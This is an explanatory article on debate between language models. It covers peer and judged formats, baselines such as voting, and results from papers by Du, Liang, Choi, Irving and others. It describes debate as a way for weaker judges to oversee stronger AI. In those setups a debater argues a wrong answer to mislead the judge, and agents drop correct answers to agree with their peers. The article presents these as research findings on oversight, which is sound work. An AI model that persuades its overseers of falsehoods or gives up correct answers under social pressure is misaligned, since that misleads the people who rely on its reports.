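# Debate between language models: does it deepen reasoning, and when does one agent dominate?

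## How a debate between language models works

In a debate between language models, several models, or several copies of one model, argue over a question. There are two formats. In peer debate, the models read one another's answers and revise their own, with the aim of reaching a better answer. In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, with the aim of helping the judge settle a question that the judge could not settle alone. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, makes the same distinction between debate for answer generation and debate for oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems by people or by weaker models. Evidence about one format does not necessarily apply to the other, because a peer debate has no judge to persuade and the two sides in a judged debate do not need to agree.

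### Agents, written reasoning and repeated attempts

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage, one small piece of text (a token) at a time. In research on debate, an agent is one running instance of such a model, with its own instructions and its own turns in the conversation. Three agents are often three copies of the same model. A debating agent usually just reads and writes text, but elsewhere the word has a broader sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for systems that pursue goals with tools such as a web browser, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight.

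Most agents write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps improve answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube", while one that wrote out its reasoning checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. But the steps are not a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, as *State over Tokens* (2025) notes, citing earlier experiments. This matters for debate because agents pass these steps to one another.

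A model may give two different answers to the same question. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A different draw early in a calculation can change the rest of it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to server load. The number of requests that a server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results.

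Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, sent three identical requests for each of 198 difficult science questions, and 22.4% of the pairs of responses disagreed. Copies of one model can therefore differ enough to have something to debate, though they can also share the same blind spots. Hao and colleagues write that their agents answer "independently", but they specify that this means only that the agents do not communicate, not that their answers are statistically independent.

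### Peer debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced peer debate. Each agent first receives only the question and writes its reasoning and answer. Researchers often call this step round 0.

The software then copies the other agents' responses into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. In the three-agent debates in *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), each agent sees the question, its own previous response and the other two agents' responses. All the agents revise at the same time, so none can respond to another's revision until the next round. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds, which was three in the paper's main runs and twelve in its longer ones.

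The designer of a debate chooses which agents read each other's responses. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested a version in which every agent reads all the others, a sparser version in which each reads only some of them, and a centralized version in which a single agent gathers the responses and writes the update.

If the agents still disagree at the end of the debate, a vote usually decides the answer, but the procedure varies considerably between experiments. In the procedure that *ARLArena* (2026) describes, the debate stops as soon as more than half the agents give the same answer, which can happen before any exchange. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) makes the vote a separate step, in which each agent reads a numbered list of everyone's final solutions and picks one, not necessarily its own. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), where the agents must work out the role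 of each player in a logic puzzle, they vote on each player's role separately and a supervising model breaks ties.

### Judged debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judged debate as a game with one winner, in which each agent tries to convince a human judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a fixed procedure for language models. For each question about a science-fiction story, one debater was assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story.

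In each of three rounds, both debaters read the arguments so far and simultaneously write their next argument, in at most 150 words. Each also has a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge can see. Debaters may quote from the story, and a tool marks the quotations that match the text, so the judge can tell which ones are accurate. After the third round, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. A debater wins when the judge picks the answer it argued for, whether or not that answer is right.

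The judge in such an experiment needs some disadvantage, such as not seeing the story, or it would not need the debaters' help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also uses mathematics, coding and logic questions on which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model. This is closer to the situation that motivates the method, in which a person has all the relevant material but still cannot tell whether a more capable system is right.

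Researchers also vary how debaters get their positions. Kenton and colleagues ran an "open" version in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other argues against it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let the second debater choose its position. A proposer writes a solution, a critic chooses whether to agree with it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a similar sequence of solution, critique, rebuttal and verdict.

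### An invented example

In an invented example, the question is how a price that rises 20% and then falls 20% compares with the original. It is 4% lower, because the rise multiplies the price by 1.2 and the fall multiplies it by 0.8, and 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. An item that cost £100 rises to £120, then falls by 20% of £120, which is £24, to £96.

Suppose three agents answer separately. Agents A and B reply that the price is unchanged because a rise and a fall of the same size cancel out. Agent C does the multiplication and replies that the price is 4% lower. The agents then read one another's responses.

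In one continuation, A works through C's calculation with a price of £100 and finds that the rise adds £20 but the fall takes off £24. A changes its answer, and so does B. C finds no reason in the other responses to doubt its multiplication, so it keeps its answer. All three end up answering that the price is 4% lower.

In another continuation, the first answers are the same word for word, but C begins its revision by noting that both other agents answered that the price is unchanged. C then writes that the two percentages are equal and opposite, that the earlier calculation overcomplicated the matter, and that the price is unchanged. A and B keep their answers. No agent has found an error in the multiplication. C's change from a correct answer to a wrong one after reading its peers' answers is a harmful flip, and the result, with every agent giving the same incorrect answer, is wrong unanimity.

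Both continuations end with all three agents in agreement, so agreement alone doesn't show which one took place. The final score can also hide a loss. A vote on the first answers would have returned "unchanged", the wrong answer, by two to one. The persuasive continuation corrects that error. The other repeats it, and a researcher who counted only correct group answers would miss that the one agent with the right answer had given it up. Under *ARLArena*'s stopping rule, the debate would have ended before C's calculation reached A and B, because they already formed a majority.

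Two debaters could argue the same question before a judge. One would have to defend "unchanged" and the other "4% lower". If the judge were unsure about percentages, the second debater could suggest trying the calculation with £100.

### What researchers compare debate with

Good answers from a debate are weak evidence that debating helped unless we know how the same models perform without it. Comparing debate with a single attempt by one agent shows whether the whole procedure beats the alternative that uses the least compute. This comparison can't show what causes any improvement, because debate simultaneously adds several attempts, a way of combining them, a second look at the question, and the other agents' arguments.

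A majority vote takes the most common answer from several attempts, with no discussion. When one model makes all the attempts, the method is called self-consistency, a name introduced by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that different correct lines of thought tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree. In the price example, the mistaken ones do agree, because the mistake is tempting. Choi and colleagues treat the vote as a debate with zero rounds of exchange. Subtracting the vote's accuracy from that of the full debate shows how much everything after the first answers contributes.

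That remainder still combines two effects, because an agent in a later round has both read its peers' responses and tried the question again. To separate them, Batra and colleagues use a reflection control, in which each agent gets the same message as in the debate, without the other agents' responses, for the same number of rounds. If A would have spotted its error about the price just from being asked again, C's calculation was not needed for the correction. The control is sensitive to wording, though. Hao and colleagues found that a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%.

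Hao and colleagues also break down the exchange by showing agents their peers' answers with and without the reasoning behind them. They count the tokens each step uses, because the amount of text a model reads and writes largely determines what it costs to run.

| Condition in Hao and colleagues | What an agent has in front of it when it last answers | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | The question | 700 |
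| Majority vote of five agents | The question | 3,500 |
| Reflection control | The question and its own first answer | 4,469 |
| Peer debate, answers only | The same, plus the other agents' answers | 4,522 |
| Peer debate with reasoning | The same, plus the other agents' reasoning | 7,019 |

Only the questions on which the five agents disagreed, about a fifth of the total, went to a second round. The last three averages in the table would be higher if every question had. Methods with the same number of rounds can also use different amounts of computation. The full debate used 57% more tokens than the reflection control, mostly because its agents also read each other's reasoning.

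Judged debate needs its own baselines. The simplest is the judge answering alone, which shows whether the debaters helped at all. Another is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single consultant argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's text limit so that the judge would have the same amount of argument to read per round as in a debate. Debate then differs by adding an opponent. In the price example, a consultant assigned "unchanged" could repeat that the two percentages cancel, and no opponent would bring up the £24. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

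Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because a consultant that must argue for a falsehood half the time will often mislead a trusting judge. Elasky and colleagues mainly compare debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. The proposer writes and defends its own solution in both conditions, and only debate adds a critic. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate one-sided case for each answer. Neither side replies to the other, so any further gain from debate measures the value of refutation.

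### Three views of what debate does

One view is that debate deepens reasoning, because an agent that is challenged rechecks its steps and finds errors it would otherwise have missed. A second view is that the gains come from voting and extra computation, and that exchanging arguments adds little. A third is that debate lets one agent override the others, so that agent influences the outcome more than its accuracy warrants.

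## The case that debate makes models reason more carefully

The argument for debate starts from a weakness of models working alone, which tend to keep an answer once they have settled on it. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) calls this "degeneration of thought": once an agent is confident in an answer, it produces no new ideas when it reflects on it, even if the answer is wrong.

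In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, one agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. An agent that expects this scrutiny should prefer claims that hold up when checked. Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead both agents to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, while each looks for details and counterarguments that the other missed. This depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent defending a false answer has to keep inventing support for it, while its opponent needs to expose only one of the inventions.

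Mercier and Sperber make a similar argument about people. In their view, cited in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), human reasoning evolved mainly as a social process, in which people arrive at knowledge by arguing with those who see things differently.

For language models, the incentive to find flaws has to come from training. An agent learns to anticipate attacks by debating many times and losing when its claims fail. The agents in most peer debates have not been trained this way. They are only instructed to examine one another's answers, and they lose nothing by agreeing. The incentive argument therefore applies mainly to judged debate between agents trained to win, while peer debate relies on criticism to give an agent ideas it would not have had alone.

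### Why a lie should lose

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali, but Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have wrongly ruled out Bali, so the exchange continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

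Alice and Bob follow a single line of argument instead of listing all the advantages of Alaska and Bali, and a debater who abandons that line for another loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. This rule keeps the debate short enough for a person to judge. In peer debate, by contrast, agents are supposed to change their answers when they see a better one.

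Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a debate can narrow a large question to a small one. In a miniature version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, which is one too many. She must also split the total between the two halves of the range, giving 15 for 1–50 and 11 for 51–100. The upper half contains only 10, so Bob challenges that figure. Alice must then split her 11 between 51–75 and 76–100. At least one of the new figures must be wrong, and Bob challenges that one. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13 without having to count the primes. If Alice had given the true total of 25, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge.

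Irving and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing debates with classes of problems in the theory of computation. Their imaginary judge can do only fast calculations, whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies a solution to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP. If two agents make one statement each, the judge can settle problems that ask whether Alice can make some statement that survives every possible reply from Bob. Each further turn adds another "some statement" or "every reply" to the problem. If the number of turns can grow with the question's length and both agents play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

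They present this as an analogy, because real agents do not play perfectly and human judges are not algorithms. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework let the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could do. They designed new debate rules that let the honest side always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The rules also cover systems that behave randomly, as language models do.

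The 2018 experiment used images instead of language. Two agents saw a picture of a handwritten digit and revealed pixels, one at a time, to a judge that saw nothing else. One agent argued honestly for the correct digit, and the other had to argue for a wrong one. The judge, an image classifier, recognized 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when the agents chose the six pixels. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

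These results depended on making the liar name its false digit in advance. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit and could win with any wrong verdict, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A fixed claim gives the honest agent something definite to refute. The experiment also favored honesty because neither agent could lie about a pixel. The liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which true evidence to show, whereas an agent that argues in words can also invent evidence.

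Irving and colleagues say the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie has to be tested separately in each setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and Michael and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis about the limit of optimal debate. A flaw in a dishonest argument helps the honest debater only if that debater can find it and the judge can recognize it.

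### The first peer debates

Du and colleagues applied mutual criticism to agents that share a goal. In most of their experiments, three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, debated for two rounds. The six tasks were arithmetic with six small numbers, grade-school math problems, choosing a good chess move, writing short biographies of computer scientists, answering exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and naming a legal chess move. The score for chess move quality is a chess program's estimate of the player's advantage after the move, and the other scores are percentages. Higher scores are better on every task.

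| Task | One agent | One agent reflecting on its answer | Majority vote of three | Debate among three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school math | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess move quality | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | not tested | 73.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | not tested | 45.2 |

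Debate had the best score on every task, but its lead over majority voting varied. The lead was almost 13 points in arithmetic. In grade-school math it was 4 points on a test of 100 problems, and each score had a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so that lead could be chance. The three votes also took less compute than the debate, because the debating agents wrote further answers after their first ones. Comparisons with equal compute are a stricter test of whether the arguments themselves helped.

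Correct answers are harder to attribute to voting when every agent started with a wrong one. In one such case, the models had to work out how long it takes Carla to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute if, 40% of the way through, her computer takes 20 minutes to restart and she has to begin again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes because it counted only the remaining 60% of the file after the restart. Google's Bard made other mistakes and answered 100 minutes, but it correctly calculated that the whole file takes 100 minutes. After reading Bard's response, ChatGPT added 40 minutes before the restart, 20 minutes for the restart and 100 minutes for the full download, and reached the right answer, 160. A vote on the first answers could not have produced 160, because neither model had proposed it. On 20 math word problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two solved 17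 by debating.

In this example, an agent uses part of a peer's work to repair its own, which is how debate is supposed to deepen reasoning. One example can't show that the peer was necessary, since ChatGPT might have noticed the mistake on a second attempt. Still, Du and colleagues report many debates in which the agents all started with wrong answers and then reached the correct one.

Du and colleagues compared two wordings of the request to revise. The wording that encouraged agents to rely more on their own solutions led to slower agreement but a more accurate final answer. Giving the agents different roles, such as professor, doctor and mathematician, raised the MMLU score from 71.1 to 74.2. More agents and more rounds helped in arithmetic, although rounds after the fourth added little.

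In the same experiments, debates usually converged on one answer, but that answer was sometimes wrong, and the agents still affirmed it confidently. Du and colleagues describe the agents as relatively "agreeable" and suggest that training models to follow instructions may be the cause. In long debates, the agents also tended to respond only to the most recent messages.

### Instructing an agent to disagree

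Liang and colleagues dealt with agreeableness by assigning one debater to disagree. Their debates have two debaters and a judge, usually all copies of GPT-3.5. The affirmative side answers first, and the negative side is told to disagree, give reasons and offer its own answer. After each round the judge decides whether the debate has reached a solution and can stop. After three rounds it has to choose the best answer. The judge has no disadvantage compared with the debaters.

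The researchers chose questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 meter per second and back down at 3, and the debaters had to find her average speed. The affirmative side averaged the two speeds and answered 2. The negative side objected that average speed is total distance divided by total time. If the hill is *d* meters long, she walks 2*d* meters in *d* + *d*/3 seconds, which gives 1.5 meters per second. The affirmative side then did the same calculation, and the judge accepted 1.5.

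On 200 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% on its own and 27.5% when it reflected on its answers. A majority vote over several attempts scored 29.5%, and debate scored 37.0%. The more capable GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate. The other main task was to translate ambiguous Chinese sentences into English. A literal translation of one sentence has an army "eat up" an enemy division, when the correct meaning is "destroy". On sentences with an ambiguous word, human translators rated GPT-3.5 at 3.14 out of 5, GPT-4 at 3.41 and GPT-3.5 with debate at 3.78. On sentences with ambiguous grammar, GPT-3.5 with debate scored only slightly higher than GPT-4.

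The first answer to such questions is usually wrong, so an agent told to reject it has an advantage. The judge chose the negative side over the affirmative by 104 to 87 with GPT-3.5 in all three roles, and by 124 to 67 with GPT-4. The same instruction could do harm on questions where the first answer is usually right. But Liang and colleagues also found gains, though smaller ones, on ordinary material. Debate scored 73.8% on grade-school math, compared with 70.2% for a single chain of thought, so the method does not depend entirely on trick questions.

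Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the debaters had to disagree. Good translations required some disagreement, but telling the debaters to disagree on every point did not give the best results, even though they followed that instruction almost perfectly. Under the milder standard instruction, they did not have to agree fully, because the aim was to find the correct answer. Liang and colleagues suspect that constant opposition turns a debate into an attempt to win. Translations also got worse when debates were forced to continue after the judge would have stopped them, and when a third or fourth debater was added. Du and colleagues found that extra agents improved results in arithmetic, so the best number seems to depend on the task and on how much text the models can handle.

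### Two reasoning models on questions of cause and effect

GPT-3.5 typically wrote short solutions. Developers have since trained reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, and these models learn to deliberate at length before responding. If they already check their own work, a debate opponent might have nothing to add.

Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, tested this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 of similar size. They took their questions from CLadder, a set of 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect at three levels. The easiest ask whether two things occur together, such as coffee drinking and high test scores. The next level asks what would happen if someone intervened, for instance by making students drink coffee. The hardest are counterfactual, such as whether Bob, who drank coffee and scored 85%, would have scored lower without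 it. Some questions use nonsense words as variables so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge.

One model, chosen at random, answers first. The other reads a short version of its reasoning and looks for flaws, but doesn't have to disagree. If it accepts the answer, the debate ends. If not, the first model reads the critique and either defends its answer or changes it. If it defends its answer, the second model has the last word.

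| Questions | Qwen3 before debate | Qwen3 after | DeepSeek-R1 before debate | DeepSeek-R1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 93.77% | 96.24% | 90.67% | 94.62% |
| Intervention | 89.80% | 93.51% | 77.29% | 89.06% |
| Counterfactual | 71.53% | 80.35% | 67.94% | 80.04% |
| All | 84.16% | 89.41% | 78.03% | 87.45% |

Each model scored higher after debate than the better model had scored before it. If DeepSeek-R1 had only deferred to Qwen3, it could not have passed Qwen3's starting score. When the models disagreed, debate changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than right answers to wrong ones. Each model improved most on the counterfactual questions, which also led to the most disagreements.

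With yes-or-no questions, two models that disagree can't both be wrong. The debate only had to select the better of two existing answers, which is easier than what ChatGPT did in the problem about Carla's download. Factors other than the quality of the arguments also affected the selection. DeepSeek-R1 conceded more often than Qwen3, and more than a fifth of its debate messages had 100 characters or fewer, sometimes just "yes" or "no". Its private deliberation was as long as Qwen3's, so it had often worked through the problem but left its reasons out of the message. Vamosi and Forkert also suspect that the first answer in a debate biases the result in its favor. They tested only one pair of models, and either model may have seen CLadder's questions in training, since CLadder dates from 2023.

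### Training one model on debates

If debate improves reasoning, a model might learn from the exchanges and later answer better without them. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on six small open models in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*. They first found that Du and colleagues' original instructions barely helped such models. Agents often dropped a correct answer to copy a confident wrong one, and when two answers conflicted, they preferred the one with the longer explanation.

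Their replacement instructions require behavior closer to what the argument for debate assumes. Each agent has to state why its own answer might be wrong, name a specific flaw in the reasoning of two peers, and add at least one new step if it changes its answer. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of a standard set of grade-school math problems, accuracy was on average 3.7 points higher than with the original debate instructions. The rate at which agents switched to a wrong answer without a new reason fell from 0.28 to 0.13.

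Three agents then debated a large set of problems, and a single model learned from the results. Its reward came mainly from matching the answer the agents had agreed on, so the training needed no answer key. After one cycle, the six models scored an average of 8.92 points higher on GSM-Plus than they had originally, and 2.38 points higher than three untrained agents debating. The smallest model rose from 42.0% to 55.9%. But one model lost 2.35 points on the standard math problems, and a second cycle of training added little or reduced accuracy.

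It is unclear how much of this improvement came from argument. Training on every problem worked better, by an average of 4.43 points, than training only on problems that led the agents to exchange critiques. The full set was larger, which may explain the difference, but it also included problems on which all the agents agreed immediately. On those, the model learned from agreement between independent attempts.

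Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, say more about what an agent needs to bring to a debate. They build on a model by Choi and colleagues, in which an agent has a degree of belief in each possible answer and updates it by counting its peers' answers. If the peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent is, counting their answers leaves the agent's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues add the agent's own assessment of the arguments, which they call private critique. The expected belief in the correct answer then becomes

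new belief = old belief + δ / (S + C)

S is the weight of the evidence the agent already has, C is the weight of what it adds in the round, and δ is the advantage of its critique. δ is positive when the critique favors the correct answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does.

Suppose an agent gives the correct answer a belief of 0.6 and has evidence with a total weight, S, of 10. It adds three peer answers, each with a weight of 1, and a critique with a weight of 2. A critique that only repeated the existing belief would put 1.2 of its weight on the correct answer. If it puts 1.6 there, the difference, δ, is 0.4, and the belief rises by 0.4/15, to about 0.627. In the next round S starts at 15, so a critique with the same δ raises the belief by only 0.4/20. If the critique favors a wrong answer, δ is negative and the agent's belief in the correct answer falls. In this account,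 debate helps only as much as agents can tell good reasoning from bad, and the benefit shrinks with each round.

One training method trains a model to compare its own solutions. The model attempts a math problem eight times, and the software shows it two of the solutions, such as ones that reached its two most common answers. The model then writes a final answer. It receives a reward for correct first attempts and for correct final answers.

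In tests on four sets of competition math problems, five copies of a model debated for one round. With ordinary training, the debate did not help an eight-billion-parameter model. A vote on the copies' answers averaged 54.2% before the debate and 53.6% after it. With self-debate training, the score rose from 56.7% to 61.6%. Smaller models gained less. The trained model also improved when it worked alone, from 52.7% to 56.3%. Some of that improvement may come from additional practice, because self-debate training had the model write up to eight more responses per problem.

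### Arguments inside a single model

A model can also develop something like a debate without seeing examples of one. Kim and colleagues studied how two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, worked through 8,262 problems, and compared them with similar models without reasoning training. They used another model to search the texts for four kinds of passage: a question followed by an answer, a shift to another approach, a conflict between views, and a reconciliation of conflicting views.

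DeepSeek-R1's text was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain self-posed questions with answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a shift in approach. For QwQ-32B the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points, and its text was also 29.3 points more likely to contain conflicting views. The comparisons control for the reasoning models' longer texts. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's text included an objection to its own assumption about which molecule was reacting, while its counterpart reached a wrong answer without any self-correction. Such passages were more common on harder problems.

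Their presence does not prove that they help, so Kim and colleagues intervened on the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into thousands of features, each responding to a recognizable kind of text. One feature responds to expressions of surprise or realization in conversation, such as "Oh!". The researchers strengthened it in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

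Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model's reasoning contained more self-questioning, self-contradiction and checking of results. This is good evidence that something connected with the feature improves reasoning, but the cause need not be an argument between viewpoints. An expression of surprise may just lead the model to check its last step. Suppressing the feature reduced the conversational passages but lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the model seems to have depended little on them for the puzzles it could already solve. Strengthening other features associated with conversation had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy on average by about 4 points more than strengthening features unrelated to conversation.

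Training experiments give further support. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and conflict between approaches became more common even though neither was rewarded. In another experiment, some models first studied solutions written as dialogues, while others studied correct single-voice solutions to the same problems. Partway through the later training, the dialogue group was ahead by 38% to 28% with one base model and by 40% to 18% with another. With the first base model, a version that had studied no solutions beforehand eventually caught up with the dialogue group, so the dialogues mainly sped up learning.

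Internal debate supports the claim that conflict between ideas improves reasoning, but it weakens the case for using separate agents. Liang and colleagues demonstrated degeneration of thought in models that predate reasoning training, but DeepSeek-R1 abandons its own approaches mid-solution, so an opponent is less necessary to make it reconsider. The two methods of training on debates also weaken the case for separate agents, since both produce a model that reasons better alone.

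The original argument relies partly on an incentive to expose errors, which an internal exchange lacks because one model writes both sides and neither side gains from the other's defeat. The model also can't raise an objection that it doesn't know how to make, though another model may be able to. In the experiment on cause and effect, both models deliberated at length before responding, yet debate still corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. Vamosi and Forkert compared the debates only with each model's first answer, so the result does not show how many of those errors a second attempt would have caught.

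## The case that voting and extra computation explain the gains

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, because any of the three could be the wrong one. A majority vote therefore gives the right answer 78.4% of the time without any debate. With five agents, the figure is 83.7%. If three agents like these debated and then voted, an accuracy of 78% would look like an 8-point gain from debating, even if the arguments had added nothing.

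The calculation assumes that each agent is right more often than wrong. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time. It also assumes that the agents err independently. A model that always answers the same 70% of questions correctly gains nothing from a vote among its copies.

In tests by Choi and colleagues, voting helped much more on arithmetic than on medical exam questions. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, and a vote of five copies got 99.0%. If the copies made mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right 95.2% of the time. The vote probably beat that because the right answer can win with only two votes if the wrong answers all differ. On the medical questions, one copy scored 78.7% and the vote scored only 79.4%, well below the 93.1% expected from independent mistakes,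 because the copies mostly failed on the same questions.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need the support of more than half the agents. Choi and colleagues prove that if the right answer is the single most likely one, a large enough vote almost always finds it. Let Δ be the gap between its probability and that of its closest rival, K the number of possible answers and N the number of agents. If N is greater than K/Δ², then

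probability that the vote is right ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

With four options and a gap of 0.2, this guarantee starts above 100 agents. At 400 agents it is only 63%, although the true figure would be close to 100%. The theorem explains why voting improves as the number of agents grows, but the measured results are more informative for groups of three or five.

### What discussion does to an agent's belief

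Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion might add nothing to the vote. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight. An agent with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer. To respond, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about probabilities, and then uses them to draw an answer. Over many responses, this agent answers correctly 60% of the time.

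After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. If *c* of the *n* answers are correct, then

new belief = (weight on the correct answer + *c*) / (total weight + *n*)

Suppose three identical agents start with weights of 6 and 4 and read all three answers. The total weight rises from 10 to 13, and there are four possible results.

| Correct answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the correct answer |
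|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 0.692 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 0.615 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 0.538 |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 0.462 |

Multiplying each new belief by its probability and adding the results gives exactly 0.6, the belief the agents started with. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is its present value. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is the usual example. A single debate may move the agents toward the truth or away from it, but across many debates these movements cancel out.

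The theorem is about one agent's belief, whereas a debate usually ends in a vote. In the example, a vote before any discussion is right 64.8% of the time. After one exchange, all three agents hold the same new belief, one of four possible beliefs, and a vote on their next answers is right 64.6% of the time. Accuracy falls slightly because the same first answers now influence all three agents, even when two of those answers happened to be wrong.

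### What the theorem assumes

In this model, a careful derivation adds the same weight as a guess. People who think debate deepens reasoning would reject that assumption, because they claim that correct answers come with better reasons and so persuade more often. The theorem is compatible with their claim, since it shows only that more rounds of discussion can't be expected to help when correct answers lack this advantage.

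In one experiment, Choi and colleagues fixed an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, so that its peers could no longer talk it out of that answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven tests rose to 82.9% after five rounds, compared with 76.9% for a vote without debate. The method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answers, but it shows that debates lose a lot of accuracy when agents abandon correct answers.

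The theorem also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. It can fail for three agents in a line, where only the middle one reads both others. If each starts with equal weights of 1 on a right and a wrong answer, and only the agent at one end answers correctly, their beliefs in the right answer become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, which puts the middle agent slightly above the average. When agents differ from the start, the group's overall belief can still be a martingale if everyone reads everyone and all agents have the same total weight.

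Finally, the agents must choose from a fixed list of answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that a creative task has no such list and that a judge rates the results on a continuous scale, so expected quality may rise from round to round. Choi and colleagues suggest that counting similar answers as the same answer could extend their model to open-ended tasks. They tried debate on summaries of 30 news articles and saw little change in the scores, but the sample was small and the scores were based on word overlap with a reference summary, which is a crude measure of quality.

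Choi and colleagues' own measurements only partly support the theorem. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agents' average accuracy on medical questions stayed at about 80% through five rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. Arithmetic accuracy was nearly flat across rounds, but it started at 54.0% in round 1, far below the 81.4% the model scored alone. The first exchange may already have lowered accuracy, which would not be expected under a martingale.

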